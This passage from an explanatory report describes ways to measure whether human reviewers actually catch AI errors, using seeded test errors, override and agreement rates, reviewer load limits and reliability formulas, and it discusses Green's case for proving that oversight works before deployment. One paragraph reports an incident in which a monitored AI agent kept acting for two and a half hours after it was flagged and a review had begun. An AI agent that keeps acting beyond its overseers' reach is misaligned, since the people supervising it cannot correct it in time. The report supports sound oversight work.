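Test cases may be easier than real errors. The office can check this by having experts review a random sample of real cases, with plenty of time. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of seeded errors but only half of the real errors that the experts find, the tests are too easy. The sample should include cases that reviewers have already approved. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a simulation of American food benefits, found that when AI flags and ordinary review were used together, failed corrections did more damage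 than missed flags because nobody looked at a flagged case a second time.

Expert checks of real cases could replace seeded errors where mistakes are common. About 12 per cent of the office's referrals are wrong, so experts would have to check roughly 420 to find 50 errors. If only 0.5 per cent were wrong, they would have to check 10,000.

As a cheaper complement, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether each error was found during review, afterwards or once the output was in use. If the office found 40 errors in review and ten later, its apparent detection rate would be 80 per cent. This is an upper limit, because it leaves out errors that nobody found. If there were another 20 of those, the true rate would be 57 per cent.

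Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded errors probably overstate how well reviewers detect real ones, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test sets secret and rotating them. The office could also occasionally ask reviewers to guess which of their recent cases were tests. If they guess better than chance, the tests need to look more like real cases.

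When real errors are very rare, testing changes the reviewers' job. If one referral in 1,000 were wrong, ten seeded errors a day would make wrong outputs about 20 times as common, which would probably make reviewers more alert. The office would then have to run the tests permanently, because the detection rate could fall once they stopped.

### What routine figures reveal

Most organisations already have figures that cost less to collect than a detection rate. They are useful as warnings, but each can mislead.

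| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | An average hides unread cases, and an open file may have no reader |
| Queue age, or how long cases have been waiting | Too few reviewers for the work | It stays low if reviewers hurry or the system refers fewer cases |
| Override rate | A sudden change in the AI or the reviewers | Its meaning depends on how often the AI is wrong |
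| Escalation rate, or the share of cases that reviewers pass to a senior colleague | Unclear rules or unusually hard cases | It is low if managers discourage questions and high if reviewers avoid responsibility |
| Agreement between two reviewers of the same case | Unclear rules, or one person who judges differently | It is high if both copy the AI |

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example of a misleading average. A recruiting manager is trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on those the software marks green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. If 20 green candidates get ten minutes each and 80 red ones get ten seconds, the average is just over two minutes, but the median is ten seconds. An organisation should therefore look at review times separately for each type of output, particularly those that harm people if wrong.

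Queue age doesn't measure what happens after a review begins. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run didn't end until two and a half hours after the review began. For systems that keep acting, the useful figure is the time from the action to the correction.

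As shown earlier, an override rate means little by itself. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 outputs and change ten, an override rate of 1 per cent:

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs | The best that ten overrides can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | One error corrected, but nine correct outputs overturned |
| 1% | 10 | All ten errors corrected |
| 5% | 50 | Ten corrected and 40 missed |
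| 10% | 100 | Ten corrected and 90 missed |

The detection rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by the AI's error rate, so reviewers who override 1 per cent of decisions catch at most a tenth of the errors when the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the UK regulator's advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. But someone reviewing a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time ought to agree with it 99 per cent of the time. The only way to distinguish this reviewer from one who approves everything unread is to check a random sample of cases carefully.

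Agreement between reviewers has a similar problem. Two people who each change 2 per cent of outputs at random agree on 96 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − B) / (1 − B)

A is the observed agreement and B is the agreement expected by chance. If the two people agree on 98 per cent of cases, kappa is only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The comparison is more informative when neither person sees the AI's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests measuring how many seeded errors reviewers catch without the AI's help, which would show whether they are losing the skill to do the task themselves.

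### Setting a limit on each reviewer's load

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, combines several of these measures in its reviewer capacity thresholds, the maximum loads mentioned earlier. The deployer sets a limit for each risk level and time period, then tracks queue age, approvals per hour, time per case, escalation rate, override rate and the detection rate for seeded errors.

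The framework gives no numbers for the limits, but the office can estimate them from seeded errors. Suppose that over several months its reviewers correct about 70 per cent of seeded errors on days when they handle up to 80 cases each, and 55 per cent on busier days. A daily limit of 80 cases each would then be reasonable, and the seven reviewers on duty normally handle about 69. If referrals doubled to 960 a day, the seven could take only 560, and the office would have to find five more people or hold back 400 cases. Busy days may also bring harder cases, so it would be better to assign different caseloads at random for a few weeks and compare the results.

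The Gradient Institute's framework also recommends replaying past near misses. Experts with enough time and resources first establish the right answer, and the organisation then compares it with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. When several agents pass work to each other, reviewers can try to reconstruct how a finished piece of work was produced, and if they can't, a faster approval screen won't help them.

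### Measuring review before deployment

An organisation can include the quality of review in its decision to deploy. READY, the method of Chatrath and colleagues mentioned earlier for its comparison of 16 AI systems, calculates the reliability of people and AI together as

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases that the AI handles alone, a is its accuracy on those cases and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The deployer picks a confidence threshold using one set of cases, then fixes it and tests it on another. Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases for each step. They also aimed five percentage points above the target when picking the threshold, because a threshold looks better on the cases used to choose it. Across the targets they tried, 95 per cent of the arrangements then passed the second test, compared with 46 per cent without the margin.

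They did not measure h but assumed it was 90 per cent, which meant that no arrangement in their study could be more than 90 per cent reliable. They then calculated the lowest value of h at which each arrangement would still meet the 76 per cent target. Reviewers had to get 68 per cent of their cases right with Claude Sonnet 5, 81 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 89 per cent with GPT-5.6-Luna. The arrangement with GPT-5.6-Luna would therefore have failed if reviewers had been slightly less accurate than assumed. A deployer should measure h with its own reviewers and use the lower end of the confidence interval, as Chatrath and colleagues recommend for an estimated value. It should repeat the qualification if the AI system or the mix of cases changes materially.

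The value of h can look flattering. At the office, 88 per cent of referred cases are right before anyone reviews them, so reviewers who approved everything would still have an h of 88 per cent. The detection rate is easier to interpret, and the office can calculate the rate it needs:

minimum detection rate = (E − T) / (E × s)

If the AI makes 96 errors a day (E), the office will tolerate 60 (T) and 60 per cent of errors reach reviewers (s), reviewers must catch at least 62.5 per cent of the errors they see. Catching 35 out of 50 errors in a test is not enough evidence that they do, since the true rate could be as low as 56 per cent. Catching 140 out of 200 is just enough. If reviewers also wrongly overturn four correct decisions a day, the minimum rises to about 70 per cent, and the office can no longer be confident that they meet it.

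### From measurements to decisions

When the detection rate is too low, the most useful way to find out whether more staff would help is to compare the rate under normal working conditions with the rate when reviewers have unlimited time.

| Finding | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch many more errors when they have plenty of time | Add reviewers, and slow the AI until they start |
| Reviewers miss many errors even with plenty of time | Give them better information or training, or appoint more experienced people |
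| Random checks find many errors in cases that nobody reviewed | Change which cases go to reviewers |
| Random checks find almost no errors in a low-risk category | Automate it and keep checking a sample |
| No affordable arrangement brings errors within the tolerance | Withdraw the system |

Suppose the office's reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors when they spend five minutes on each referral and 90 per cent when they spend seven and a half. As calculated earlier, the office needs about ten reviewers on duty for the longer reviews, instead of seven. Until it has hired them, it could slow the AI from 600 applications an hour to 400. Referrals would fall from 60 an hour to 40, and the existing team could spend seven and a half minutes on each. Applicants would wait longer, so slowing the AI suits a temporary shortage better than a permanent one.

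Deployers can free reviewers without hiring anyone by automating some cases. If experts check 300 simple address changes and find no errors, at most about 1 per cent of such changes are likely to be wrong. If each error costs €50 and reviewers catch 70 per cent of them, reviewing an address change saves at most about 35 cents on average and costs at least €5. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that, at high volume, auditing a sample of well-bounded actions catches more errors than approving every action. This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no experiment, so a deployer should test it before dropping approvals that protect people from serious harm. In the UK, removing meaningful review from a significant decision also triggers the legal safeguards described earlier, as the ICO reminded employers who use recruitment software.

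Withdrawing the system is the right choice when review cannot reduce errors enough. If the office could tolerate only 30 wrong decisions a day, the 38 errors in cases it doesn't refer for review would be too many. Reviewing every case would leave at least 29 errors and cost ten times as much. Managers should agree on the limit before they see the results, because raising it is tempting once they have bought the system.

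They should also practise taking the AI out of use. Gaube and colleagues count taking over from a failing AI as a form of effective oversight, and seeded errors don't test this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends timing drills in which staff stop the system. The office could then process a few hundred cases by hand to see whether its fallback works.

### Who should have to prove that oversight works

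Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that organisations should look for evidence that oversight works before they start using a system. Most do so only afterwards, if at all. He examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they were based on the assumption that oversight works. None required an agency to test, before deployment, how people and the algorithm worked together. In his view, relying on untested oversight gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and suppliers blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

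For high-stakes government decisions, Green proposes presuming human oversight ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. The more a decision needs individual judgement, and the less trustworthy the algorithm is, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. The agency would then test the proposed oversight in quick online experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would do the work. It would publish the evidence and wait for approval from the public or an elected body, such as a city council. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring the system, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

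Cost is one objection to testing. If the office prepares 200 seeded errors at 20 minutes each, the preparation and the reviews together cost about €7,750, or 8 per cent of what it spends on reviewing in a month. A large office can afford this, but a small council may not be able to. Councils that buy the same system could share a set of test cases or require the provider to supply one, so that each council would only have to test its own reviewers. Green also limits testing to high-stakes decisions, so agencies would not have to test the oversight of low-stakes systems such as spam filters.

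Oversight is hard to test fully before deployment. Online volunteers can reveal a confusing screen, but the differences between radiologists suggest that volunteers are a poor guide to how experienced staff will perform. A short experiment with professionals cannot show how they will behave after a year of mostly correct outputs. For systems of several interacting agents, the Gradient Institute's framework describes a wide gap between what organisations can test beforehand and what happens in use. It suggests that they might instead assess an agent as they would an apprentice, building up evidence over time. Delaying deployment for more testing also leads to more serious mistakes if the AI would make fewer of them than the staff who now decide alone.

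Green's presumption is still reasonable for decisions that can take away someone's income, home or liberty, because the agency, not the people affected, controls the evidence. The agency need not have complete proof before the first case. It could start with a small share of its caseload, have experienced staff decide those cases without seeing the AI's answer, and let the AI handle more only when measured detection rates are high enough. Public approval would still matter, because a high detection rate does not establish that the government should use the system. Green thinks police facial recognition, for example, would remain unjust even if reviewers caught every false match.
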